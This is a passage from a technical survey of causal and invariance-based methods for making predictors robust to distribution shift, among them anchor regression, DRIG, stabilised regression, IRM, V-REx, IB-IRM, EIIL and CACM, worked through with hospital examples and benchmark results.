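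Finally, the developer has to know the label's equation wherever new cases may fall. If the equation is linear, learning it over a short range is enough, because the same line holds everywhere. If it is curved, new data should stay within the range of the training data unless the developer can make further assumptions. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if the equation may be any continuous function, then for every predictor there is a model that fits the training distribution perfectly but under which the predictor's worst-case risk exceeds the best achievable risk by an arbitrarily large amount.

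Limiting the steepness of the curve helps a little. Suppose the slope never exceeds K and new cases lie at most δ outside the training range. If every intervention in the class removes the influence of hidden confounders on the features, a predictor that is correct within the range has a worst-case risk at most 4δ²K² above the best achievable. With a slope limit of 1 and patients whose exposure is up to half a unit outside the range, this bound is 1, as large as the noise variance in the running example. Christiansen and colleagues' method, NILE, instead assumes that the curve continues as a straight line beyond the data, which gives an exact guarantee only if the assumption is true.

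### The price in the running example

The best predictor for a hospital with c = 1 is (X1 + X2)/2. At a hospital with sensitivity c, its mean squared error is

(1 − c)²/4 + (1 − c/2)² + 1/4

At c = 1 this is 0.5, half the causal predictor's error of 1. At c = −1, where the reading falls as severity rises, it is 3.5. It exceeds the causal predictor's error only if c is below 0.38 or above 2.62. A hospital group that is confident its analysers all have sensitivities between 0.5 and 2.5 can therefore use both features with a worst-case risk of 0.875, lower than with exposure alone.

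The theorem also gives no guarantee about average performance. If c varies between hospitals with mean 1 and variance s², the average error of (X1 + X2)/2 is 0.5 + s²/2, so the causal predictor is better on average only if s² is greater than 1. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues compare the invariant predictor with least squares on the pooled training data in a model of the same form, where an effect of the label has a different coefficient in each environment. The invariant predictor has the lower average error in unseen environments if the coefficients have mean zero, or if they have some other mean but vary enough. How much such coefficients vary in practice has to be measured.

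A developer who gives up the causal predictor risks assuming the wrong class of shifts. Christiansen and colleagues show that the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk for one class of interventions is at least as good as the causal function on any smaller class. If the real interventions fall outside the assumed class, that predictor can be worse than the causal function. In the example, a group that assumed sensitivities between 0.5 and 2.5 and then bought an analyser with c = 4 would have an error of 3.5.

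### Instrumental variables

In intensive care, doctors give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to the sickest patients. Vasopressor use is therefore associated with death even if the drugs help, and the association can change with a hospital's treatment policy. One way to separate the effect of such a treatment from the effect of an unmeasured illness is to use an instrumental variable, which influences the feature (vasopressor use), is unrelated to the hidden confounder (the illness), and affects the label (death) only through the feature.

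Rothenhäusler and colleagues use a small model that we can read as two hospitals with different prescribing habits:

A = 1 or −1, with equal probability

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

Here A is the hospital, X the dose of a drug, H the unrecorded severity of illness and Y a later blood measurement. H and both noise terms follow N(0,1). The causal coefficient of X is 1, but least squares gives 1.67 because patients with a high dose also tend to have a high H. The hospital is a valid instrument because it directly changes only the dose. The average dose and the average Y both differ by 2 between the hospitals, so the estimated coefficient is 2/2 = 1. With several features, the usual procedure is two-stage least squares, which first predicts the features from the instruments and then regresses the label on those predictions.

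The conditions are hard to meet. Hospitals with different prescribing habits may also have different patients, in which case A affects H and the estimate is wrong. Estimation also requires at least as many independent instruments as features.

### Anchor regression

Anchor regression relaxes these conditions and gives up the aim of finding the causal coefficients. It needs an anchor A, a variable that nothing else in the system influences, such as the hospital or the date. The anchor may affect the features, the label and hidden confounders. Writing R = Y − b′X for the prediction error, the method chooses b to minimise

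E[(R − E[R|A])²] + γ·E[(E[R|A])²]

If the anchor is a hospital, the first term is the variation of the errors within hospitals and the second measures how far each hospital's average error is from zero. With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares. As γ goes to infinity, the method approaches the instrumental variables solution. With γ = 0, it ignores all differences between hospitals, which is the same as adjusting for A. The computation only requires multiplying each hospital's average of every variable by √γ, leaving the deviations from the average as they are, and running least squares. The estimates match the k-class estimators that econometricians have used since the 1950s.

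In the two-hospital model, the anchor regression coefficient is (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). The table shows the mean squared error at a new hospital where the average dose is t. The average doses at the two training hospitals were 1 and −1.

| Average dose t | Adjusting for A (γ = 0) | Least squares (γ = 1) | Anchor regression (γ = 5) | Instrumental variables (γ = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
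| 1 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 28.0 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient has the same error at every shift, but it has the lowest error of the four only at the largest shift. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that anchor regression minimises the worst-case risk over shifts up to a certain size. In this model, γ = 5 minimises the worst-case risk over t between −√5 and √5, or about ±2.2.

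In general, the method protects against any vector of shifts v that satisfies

vv′ ⪯ γ·M·E[AA′]·M′

where M records how strongly the anchors move each variable, and ⪯ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. In words, a new environment may differ in the same directions as the training environments did, and the squared size of the shift may be up to γ times as large. A direction in which the training hospitals never differed gets no protection at any γ. The protected directions can include shifts in the label or in a hidden confounder, if the anchor moved these during training. Causal coefficients lack this protection. In a variant of the example where H shifts instead of the dose, the true causal coefficient has a larger error than both least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift.

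Anchor regression also responds only to differences in averages. Suppose all the analysers in the running example have c = 1, but those at half the hospitals read one unit too high and the rest read one unit too low. Anchor regression then gives the reading a weight of 1/(2 + γ), which shrinks towards the causal value of zero as γ grows. But if hospitals A and B instead have sensitivities of 1 and 2 and the same distribution of exposure, every variable averages zero at both. The penalty is then zero for all coefficients, so anchor regression gives the same answer as least squares for any γ.

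Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested prediction on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They predicted the square root of the count from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, and used the day as the anchor. They split the period into five consecutive blocks, trained on four and tested on the fifth. On hard days, at the 90th percentile of daily error, a γ of about 2 worked best and reduced the error by 10 per cent compared with least squares. On the easiest days, a γ below 1 did better, as the theory implies. The 10 per cent figure is somewhat optimistic because they chose γ by its performance on the held-out days.

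### DRIG: using changes in variance

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, extend anchor regression to shifts that change more than averages. Their method is called Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG). Let L_e(b) be the mean squared error of coefficients b in environment e, and let L_min(b) be the smallest of these errors. DRIG minimises

L_min(b) + γ · Σ wₑ·(L_e(b) − L_min(b))

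where the weights wₑ add up to 1. With γ = 1 this is again least squares on the pooled data. A larger γ penalises coefficients that do much worse in some environments than in the best one. If the environments differ only in averages and one of them is unshifted, DRIG and anchor regression have the same objective.

Suppose that both hospitals in the running example have c = 1, but B's analyser is less precise, with a noise variance of 3 instead of 1. All averages are still equal, so anchor regression gives the reading its least-squares weight of 1/3 at every γ. DRIG gives it a weight of 1/(2 + γ), because the reading is what makes the errors at B larger. Its guarantee is wider in the same way. It minimises worst-case risk over all new environments in which the second moments of the noise are at most

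S₀ + γ · Σ wₑ·(Sₑ − S₀)

where Sₑ is the matrix of second moments of the noise in environment e and S₀ is that of a reference environment. With two training environments, anchor regression can protect against shifts in at most two dimensions, whereas DRIG can protect against shifts in every direction if the interventions affected all the variables.

The guarantee requires the reference environment to have the smallest second moments, meaning that no combination of the variables varies less in another environment. Shen and colleagues can weaken this condition but not drop it. For example, if hospitals A and B have equal weights and analyser sensitivities of 1 and 2, neither can serve as the reference. The predictor (X1 + X2)/2 happens to have an error of 0.5 at both hospitals, so DRIG does not penalise it and selects it for every γ above 2. Yet its error is 3.5 when the sensitivity c is −1.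 Equal errors across training environments are weaker evidence of stability than an equal conditional distribution, which invariant causal prediction tests for.

Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on single human cells by predicting the activity of one gene from that of nine others. The training data were 11,485 untreated cells and ten environments of 100 to 500 cells, in each of which experimenters had intervened on one of the ten genes. The test environments were interventions on genes outside the model. From several hundred of these, the researchers kept the 50 on which least squares, fitted to the untreated cells, did worst. DRIG's largest error across these 50 fell as γ grew and levelled off at a γ of about 5, and DRIG generally did better than anchor regression. Selecting environments where least squares does badly makes any alternative to it look good, so the comparison with anchor regression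 is more informative.

In a second test, closer to a hospital's problem, Shen and colleagues used 31 features to predict the heart rate of intensive care patients two to three days after admission. They trained on 784 patients from four regions of the United States and tested on 67 from a Boston hospital. DRIG had a lower error than pooled least squares, but anchor regression did not. The data violated the condition about the reference environment, so the result suggests that DRIG can work without it, though the test set was small.

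### The stable blanket

Anchor regression and DRIG reduce the weight of unstable features. Another approach keeps or drops whole features. An effect of the label is harmful only if its mechanism shifts, so this approach can keep effects whose mechanisms are stable. Suppose the hospital also records X3 = Y + noise, a second measurement made with equipment that is the same everywhere. The predictor (X1 + X3)/2 has an error of 0.5 at every value of c. Using only causal parents would double the error and give no extra protection against a new analyser.

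*Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) calls the right set of features in such cases the stable blanket. A label's Markov blanket is the smallest set of features that makes all the others irrelevant for predicting it. It consists of the label's parents, its direct effects, and the other parents of those effects. To get the stable blanket, we discard every direct effect of the label whose own mechanism shifts, along with everything downstream of it, and then take the smallest set of the remaining features that makes the rest of them irrelevant. In the example, the Markov blanket is {X1, X2, X3}, the stable blanket is {X1, X3} and the only parent is X1. If nothing shifts, the stable blanket is the whole Markov blanket, and if every feature's mechanism shifts, it contains only the parents.

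Pfister and colleagues prove that the stable blanket has the lowest mean squared error among all sets of features that give the same expected label in every environment. This is consistent with the worst-case theorem, which also allows interventions on X3. The result doesn't establish which stable features minimise worst-case risk. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) proves that a predictor built on all the stable features can have a higher worst-case risk than one built on a subset of them.

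Pfister and colleagues propose stabilised regression, which estimates a predictor of this kind when the graph is unknown. It fits a regression on each subset of features, tests whether the fit is the same in all environments, and discards the subsets that fail. It then averages the predictions of the remaining subsets that predict about as well as the best one. Invariant causal prediction instead intersects the subsets that pass, so stabilised regression is better suited to a developer who wants a classifier more than an explanation. With more than about 15 features, the developer has to screen them first and sample perhaps 1,000 subsets.

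The main test simulated 1,000 random linear models of 11 variables and shifted four features in each. The shifts were between −1 and 1 in the five training environments and between −10 and 10 in the ten test environments. In 542 of the models, the stable blanket and the Markov blanket were the same, and most methods predicted about equally well. In the other 458, only stabilised regression and instrumental variables generalised to the test environments, and stabilised regression had the lower error. Anchor regression failed because Pfister and colleagues chose its γ by cross-validation on the training environments, which gave a value far too small for shifts ten times as large. The simulation therefore favours methods that do not depend on the size of the shift. In theory, anchor regression would do well if the test shifts were no larger than the training shifts.

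### From predicted values to classes

The argument for the worst-case theorem does not depend on squared error, so it also applies to classification. An adversary can make the other features useless for predicting the class, and the best prediction is then the probability of the class given the invariant set. But the guarantees of anchor regression and DRIG rely on linear equations with additive noise in the label, and a binary label doesn't have such an equation.

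The size of shift that a predictor can tolerate also changes when its predictions are used to classify. Suppose the hospital calls a patient "severe" if severity is above average, and classifies by whether the prediction is above zero. A classifier that uses exposure alone is right 75 per cent of the time at every value of c. One that uses (X1 + X2)/2 is right 83 per cent of the time at c = 1 and 33 per cent at c = −1. The two are equally accurate at c = 0.37, close to the lower crossover for squared error, but accuracy has no upper crossover. At c = 3, the second classifier's predictions are much too large, but it is right 92 per cent of the time because a more sensitive reading rarely puts a patient on the wrong side of zero. This result depends on the threshold. If "severe" means a severity above 2 and the classifier uses the same cutoff, about 8 per cent of patients qualify, but the classifier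 flags 22 per cent at c = 3.

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to classification. It replaces the prediction error with a score residual, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's output, an approach from *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021). The penalty then discourages differences in the average score residual between hospitals. The paper also replaces the linear model with boosted decision trees, which sum the predictions of many small trees. Trees predict a constant outside the training range, so an unusual input cannot produce an extreme prediction. There is no proof that γ corresponds to a size of shift for this nonlinear version.

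They tested both versions on 400,000 intensive care patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. Six databases were used for training, and each was also held out in turn as the unseen target. The other three, which differed most from the rest, were used only as targets. One task was to predict acute kidney injury within 48 hours, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a model picks out rare cases. At the best values of γ, the penalty improved this area by about 1 per cent for some targets and by about 4 per cent for a Chinese children's hospital, the most unusual of the nine. Gains were similar in the related task of predicting creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. For several targets, a model trained only on local data would have needed about twice as many patients to match the improvement.

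A developer might not get these gains, because the best γ depends on the new hospital. Londschien and colleagues tried choosing γ by leaving out one training database at a time. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for hospitals like those in training but too small for the three most dissimilar databases, where protection would have helped most.

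## Can invariance be learned from images and text?

The methods so far select or weight features that someone has already defined, such as exposure or a laboratory reading. An image classifier receives many thousands of pixel values instead. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the difficulty with a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most of the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so the classifier learns to recognise the landscape and misclassifies a cow on a beach.

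The label has no causal parents among an image's pixels for a subset search to find, because causal relations hold between the things in front of the camera. The same pixel can also show part of an animal in one photograph and part of the background in the next. Words raise a similar problem, since "great" means something different after "not". Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) therefore learns new features from the raw input and looks for invariance in those.

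### One classifier for every environment

IRM splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into new features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. Let Rₑ be the expected loss in environment e. The developer solves

minimise Σ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w

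For squared error and the usual classification loss, the constraint means that E[Y|Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment where the value h occurs. Suppose 80 per cent of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90 per cent in another's. The constraint rules out a Φ that encodes only the landscape, because the best classifier on top of it differs between the two countries. A Φ that encodes the animal's shape can satisfy the constraint, since the same classifier can be best in both.

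This requirement is weaker than the one in invariant causal prediction because only the expected label has to match across environments, so the labels may be noisier in one environment than in another. A representation that discards everything about the input can satisfy the constraint, so the objective also minimises the loss.

### The gradient penalty

The problem has two levels, because checking a single candidate Φ requires finding the best classifier in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues first considered penalising the distance between w and each environment's best classifier. In a simple linear example, this penalty jumps at exactly the solution they wanted, and it also approaches zero as the representation puts more and more weight on the unstable feature. Their practical version, IRMv1, avoids both problems. It lets Φ output the prediction itself, fixes w at the number 1,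 and minimises

Σ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ·(dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

The derivative measures whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in environment e. With λ = 0, the objective is ERM. A larger λ imposes the constraint more strictly. A developer can train a neural network on this objective with ordinary gradient methods.

In the running example, the best multiple of the laboratory reading X2 differs between hospitals A and B, so any predictor b·X2 with b ≠ 0 incurs a penalty, while the causal predictor X1 does not.

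### Penalising differences in risk

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a simpler penalty. Its main method, V-REx, minimises

Σ Rₑ(f) + β·Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)

where f is the predictor and the variance is taken over the m training environments. If a predictor's loss hardly changes between the training environments, the reasoning goes, it should also change little when the same kinds of shift become larger. A large β can make V-REx accept a higher loss in the easiest environment in order to bring the losses together.

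V-REx also responds to changes in the distribution of the inputs, which IRM largely ignores. However, it cannot distinguish a poor fit from noise that no predictor could remove. If one hospital's labels are noisier than the others', V-REx can equalise the losses only by predicting worse at the other hospitals, so IRM has the advantage. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) slightly changes V-REx's penalty to give it a firmer theoretical basis.

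### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, which they built from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. They flipped 25 per cent of the labels at random, so even a classifier that read every digit correctly would be right only 75 per cent of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. Colour agreed with the resulting label 90 per cent of the time in one training environment, 80 per cent in the other and 10 per cent in the test environment. The digit is a cause of the label, and colour is an anti-causal feature whose mechanism shifts. During training, colour predicts the label better than the digit does.

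The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the original experiments of 2019 and 2020.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

IRMv1 and V-REx came close to the greyscale model, which cannot use colour. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the IRMv1 settings, such as λ, were chosen partly by performance on the test environment, whereas the ERM settings were arbitrary. The V-REx experiment reused the IRMv1 settings. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with random settings and squared error, IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than ERM, but the network with the best IRMv1 objective in training did worse on the test environment than a predictor that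 always outputs zero. A developer with no data from the new environment could not have identified the good networks. Researchers who chose settings from the training environments alone got about 52 per cent accuracy from all three methods on the version of Colored MNIST in DomainBed, a benchmark suite.

The results also depend on how the training environments differ. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* describes three variants of Colored MNIST in which the training environments also contain different mixes of classes, digits or shades. V-REx beat IRMv1 in all three. In a search over 340 settings with strongly unbalanced environments, IRMv1 never did better than chance, while V-REx beat chance in 2 to 24 per cent of trials, depending on the variant.

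### How many environments are enough?

Two environments can be too few even in the running example. Suppose hospitals A and B have analyser sensitivities of 1 and 2 and the same distribution of exposure. Only three linear predictors then have no IRMv1 penalty: X1, the useless predictor 0, and (X2 − X1)/2. The third also satisfies the full IRM constraint, because the expected severity given its value equals that value at both hospitals. Its mean squared error is 1.5 at A and 0.5 at B, which averages to 1, the same as for X1. The causal predictor therefore scores no better on the objective. At a hospital with a sensitivity of −1, the mean squared error of (X2 − X1)/2 would be 6.5.

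V-REx rejects this predictor because its errors differ between the two hospitals. Like DRIG, however, V-REx chooses (X1 + X2)/2, whose errors are equal. Adding a third hospital with any other sensitivity fixes both IRM and V-REx, because each method's condition is a quadratic equation in c, which has at most two solutions. The V-REx paper proves by the same argument that equal losses identify the causal coefficients in a linear model if the environments include three different interventions on every feature.

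Arjovsky and colleagues prove a more general result for linear IRM. If the input has d dimensions and the representation has rank r, about d − r + d/r sufficiently varied environments ensure that an invariance found in training also holds in all other environments. The developer need not observe the features separately, because the input can be a linear mixture of them. The formula gives three hospitals in the running example, where d = 2 and r = 1, but an impractical number of environments for images. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that two environments would often be enough in practice, as they were on Colored MNIST, but could not prove a corresponding result for nonlinear representations.

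Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, derive exactly how many environments IRM needs in a model of classification. Each class has some features whose distribution is the same in every environment, and d_e features whose average differs between environments. The input is a linear mixture of both. With unlimited data from E environments, IRM finds the best classifier based on the stable features if E is greater than d_e. Otherwise, its optimum uses unstable features. If photographs have 100 independent aspects of background that vary in this way, the developer needs at least 101 environments.

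The proof for small E constructs a weighted sum of the unstable features to which the best classifier gives the same weight in every environment. This requirement gives one linear equation per environment, with d_e weights to choose. If E is at most d_e and the averages are linearly independent, the equations have a solution. The sum then satisfies the constraint, and adding it to the stable features reduces the training loss, so a predictor that includes it does better on IRM's objective than one that uses the stable features alone. Under slightly stronger conditions, a predictor that uses *only* unstable features satisfies the constraint and makes fewer errors than the best stable classifier in every training environment.

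More environments may not help if the representation can be nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that outputs only the stable features when an input's unstable features are close to those in training, and all the features otherwise. In high dimensions almost no training cases are of the second kind, so the IRMv1 penalty is exponentially small and a developer would need exponentially many cases to detect the problem. But most inputs from a sufficiently different environment are of that kind, and on them the predictor behaves like ERM. If the associations between the unstable features and the label reverse strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than 97 per cent of the time. The same construction works against V-REx and similar penalties.

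This proves that such a predictor exists but leaves open whether training would produce it. Training evidently did not produce one in the networks that did well on Colored MNIST. Still, a low penalty does not guarantee good performance in a distant environment unless something besides the objective, such as the network's architecture, rules out such predictors.

The concern also applies to maximal coding rate reduction, a different way of learning representations that trains a network to keep each class compact and to place different classes in separate directions. In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (September 2026) add the requirement that one coding operator be optimal in every training environment, by analogy with IRM. They prove that a representation based entirely on an unstable feature can meet this requirement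 even when a perfectly reliable feature is available. A classifier built on that representation can get almost every case wrong when the unstable feature's association with the class reverses.

### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

Kamath and colleagues identify a separate problem caused by fixing the classifier w as a single number. They reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit's class and one for the colour, with a label of 1 or −1. With the original error rates, full IRM and its single-number version both choose the predictor that uses only the digit. The table covers a case where the digit disagrees with the label only 10 per cent of the time, and the colour disagrees 20 per cent of the time in one training environment and 25 per cent in the other. It shows half the mean squared error of each optimal predictor, with λ taken to infinity for the single-number version.

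| Method | Colour wrong 20% | Colour wrong 25% | Colour wrong 90% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with w a single number | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The single-number version has the highest test loss because it depends on colour even more than ERM does. Its output has the sign of the digit and a magnitude of about 0.96 when digit and colour agree and 0.29 when they disagree. For squared error, the penalty is zero if E[Φ²] = E[ΦY]. In this example, both sides are linear functions of the colour's error rate, so a predictor that satisfies the equation in two environments satisfies it in all of them. Additional environments therefore don't rule it out. They help only if they raise colour's average error rate above about 28 per cent, where the digit-only predictor becomes the better choice.

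A more flexible w would expose the problem. Count a label as positive when it matches the digit and negative when it doesn't. When digit and colour disagree, the average label is then 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other, so no function of the output can be right in both environments. When w is a single number, it can only rescale all the outputs together, so errors that cancel out go undetected.

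All three predictors assign the same classes in this example, because each follows the sign of the digit. Only the predicted probabilities get worse, which matters if a hospital uses them to rank patients or sets a threshold other than one half. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with these error rates, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM, and the two had about the same test loss.

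Even full IRM can select a poor predictor when several are invariant. In another example, two features each have a stable relation to the label, but the loss from using the second depends on the environment. If that loss is lower than the first feature's in all the training environments, IRM selects the second feature, even though its worst-case risk is higher.

Sampling error in finite data can also make IRM fail. With a digit error rate of 25 per cent and colour error rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, exact IRM learns to predict from the digit. Kamath and colleagues changed these rates by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might, and found that the single-number version then returned the zero predictor. IRMv1 allows small violations of the invariance constraint if λ is finite, but they knew of no principled way to choose λ.

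### What the information bottleneck repairs

The label noise in Colored MNIST creates a difference between environments that IRM can detect. Colour is an effect of the noisy label, so it contains information about the label that the digit lacks, and how useful that information is varies between environments. In most image datasets, people assign the label by looking at the object, so the background adds no information about the label once the object's shape is known. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) calls stable features of this kind fully informative and shows that IRM has no advantage over ERM when the stable features are fully informative.

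For example, suppose shape s and background b are each 1 or −1 in training, and the label equals s. The classifiers sign(s) and sign(s + 0.5b) make no errors in any training environment, so both satisfy the constraint under the zero-one loss. If a new environment contains backgrounds with b = −3, the second classifier misclassifies every such case with s = 1.

Ahuja and colleagues add a third term to IRMv1, the variance of the predictor's output, as a proxy for its entropy. Among predictors that do equally well in training, this term favours the one that retains the least information about the input, here the predictor sign(s). They call the result IB-IRM, or IB-ERM without the invariance penalty. In a linear model with fully informative features, they prove that both versions work even if the unstable features take new values, as long as the stable ones do not. If the stable features can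 also take new values, and the classes are separated by a gap in training, no algorithm can guarantee success, because many boundaries in the gap fit the training data equally well.

Ahuja and colleagues compared the methods on two versions of Colored MNIST and two sets of photographs, Terra Incognita (wild animals) and COCO (everyday objects). The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Data | ERM | IRMv1 | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
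|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, original | 16.8 | 67.0 | 50.2 | 67.7 |
| Colored MNIST, digit fully informative | 60.3 | 61.5 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8 | 54.6 | 56.4 | 54.1 |
| COCO | 22.7 | 18.5 | 31.7 | 25.1 |

The added term helps where the theory predicts, but on both sets of photographs IB-ERM did better than IB-IRM, so the gain there came from compression rather than from the invariance penalty. The term does not fix the other failures. When the stable features are only partly informative, the guarantee for IB-IRM still needs more than 2d environments. IB-IRM also contains the IRMv1 penalty, so Ahuja and colleagues accept that the criticisms of that penalty apply to their method. Their theory covers only the linear case. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) proposes a causal approach to the nonlinear case, but Ahuja and colleagues describe it as needing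 strong assumptions about how the hidden features depend on one another.

### When nobody has recorded the environments

All these methods need to know which environment each case came from. Large collections of images or text often lack this information, or contain so much of it that the developer doesn't know whether to divide the data by device, department or date. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose to infer the environments from the data. Their method, EIIL, works as follows:

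1. Train a reference classifier, usually by ERM.
2. Keep it fixed and divide the training cases into two groups so that its IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
3. Treat the groups as environments and train a new classifier with IRM, or with a method that minimises the loss in the worst group.

On Colored MNIST, the reference classifier relies mainly on colour. It looks least invariant when the examples are split by whether colour agrees with the label. The agreement rates are then 100 per cent in one group and 0 per cent in the other, compared with 90 and 80 per cent in the original environments. IRM did better with the inferred environments than with the original ones. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) uses the same technique to apply invariant learning to Colored MNIST with data from only one environment.

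Creager and colleagues also tried EIIL on Waterbirds, a set of images in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. EIIL improved accuracy by 18 per cent over ERM in the worst group, where a group is a combination of bird type and background. The approach is not limited to images, since worst-group accuracy also rose significantly on CivilComments, a collection of online comments.

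The division uses the label, which invariant causal prediction does not allow because it can destroy the invariance the developer is looking for. This does no harm on Colored MNIST, where errors in colour are independent of both the digit and the label, so the digit still agrees with the label 75 per cent of the time in each group. But the result depends on the reference classifier having learned the wrong feature, colour. If it relied on the digit alone, the same procedure would put cases where the digit agrees with the label in one group and the remaining cases in the other. The digit would then look unstable, while colour would agree with the label equally often in both groups, so IRM would discard the digit and keep the colour.

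## How does the way the data arose decide which invariance to impose?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is one of several methods that train "invariant" representations. These methods impose different constraints that can conflict. Which constraint helps depends on the causal graph that links the label, the features and the differences between environments.

### Three constraints that conflict

Let E be the environment, Y the label and φ the representation. Most methods impose one of the following constraints or a weaker version of it.

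| Constraint | Meaning | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| φ independent of E | The representation has the same distribution everywhere | DANN, CORAL |
| Y independent of E given φ | The same value of φ implies the same label probabilities everywhere | Invariant causal prediction, IRM |
| φ independent of E given Y | Within each class, φ has the same distribution everywhere | CDANN |

DANN, for example, trains a second network to guess the environment from φ, and penalises the first network when the guesses are good.

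The symptom in the earlier example is equally common among ill patients at a specialist clinic and a general practice, and equally common among healthy patients at both, so it satisfies the third constraint. But a larger share of the clinic's patients are ill. The symptom is therefore more common at the clinic, which violates the first constraint, and a patient who has it is more likely to be ill at the clinic, which violates the second. A developer who strictly enforced either of those two constraints would have to discard a useful symptom.

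If there are two classes and their shares differ between environments, an informative but imperfect representation φ cannot satisfy any two of the constraints. The first and second together would make the joint distribution of φ and Y, and therefore the class shares, the same in every environment. The first and third can both hold only if φ has the same distribution in both classes, in which case it carries no information about the class. The second and third conflict by Bayes' theorem, since a change in prevalence changes the probability of illness given φ unless φ determines who is ill. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, point out that fairness researchers have proved similar impossibility results for the same constraints, with a sensitive attribute in place of the environment.

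The constraints do not conflict if the class proportions and the label's relation to the stable feature are the same in every environment. In the original Colored MNIST, the digit satisfies all three constraints, so success on that test cannot show which one a hospital should use.

### Four kinds of spurious attribute

*Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) derives the right constraint from the causal graph. Kaur and colleagues assume that an image's pixels depend on causal features X_c, such as an animal's shape, which determine the label, and on attributes A, such as the background, which do not affect the label. X_c is not observed, but the graph implies certain independences between X_c and the attributes. They prove that the representation must satisfy the same independences. Otherwise, some change in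 the association between attribute and label will change the predictor's error.

They distinguish four types of attribute by their relation to the label.

| Type | Relation to the label | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | Slide staining, when the label is a tumour | φ independent of A, with or without Y held fixed |
| Causal | The label causes the attribute | Background in Waterbirds, chosen to suit the bird | φ independent of A given Y |
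| Confounded | They share a cause | Demographic group, when the label is a comment's toxicity | φ independent of A |
| Selected | Both affect which cases enter the data | A second disease on the hospital ward | φ independent of A given Y |

We derive these constraints by tracing the paths between X_c and A. A path is closed, meaning it carries no association, if we hold fixed a common cause or the middle variable of a chain along it. A path through a common effect carries association only if we hold fixed that effect or something it causes. The path X_c → image ← A is therefore closed in all four graphs.

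A causal attribute also has the path X_c → Y → A. Shape determines the type of bird, which determines the background, so shape and background are associated. Making φ independent of the background would therefore force the network to discard information about shape. Holding the type of bird fixed blocks the path, which gives the constraint in the table.

When a confounded attribute A shares a common cause C with the label Y, the path from the causal feature X_c to A is X_c → Y ← C → A. Y is a common effect of X_c and C, so X_c and A are independent until we hold Y fixed. Suppose X_c and C are independent coin tosses, Y occurs if either lands heads, and A is a copy of C. Among the cases where Y occurs, A is always heads if X_c is tails, but only half the time if X_c is heads. A penalty on differences between values of A within each class would therefore penalise the causal feature.

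The developer must hold the label fixed for the causal type but must not do so for the confounded type, so no single constraint is valid for every type. Kaur and colleagues conclude that any algorithm with one fixed constraint will fail on some dataset. This may explain why methods that do well under one kind of shift often do badly under another. If the causal features are also distributed differently across environments, for example because one hospital sees more women than another, the developer must also hold the environment fixed.

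The result depends on the direction of prediction. Kaur and colleagues also list the constraints for graphs in which the label causes the stable features, as a disease causes symptoms. For a confounded attribute, the path is X_c ← Y ← C → A, and conditioning on Y blocks it. In these graphs, "φ independent of A given Y" is valid for all four types, so it is a safe default among these constraints for a developer who knows that the problem is anti-causal.

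### Choosing the constraints with CACM

Kaur and colleagues turn the derivation into an algorithm, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM). The developer first states the type of each recorded attribute, or supplies a causal graph from which the program derives the constraints. The program then trains a network on the ordinary loss plus a penalty for each attribute. For a causal attribute the penalty is

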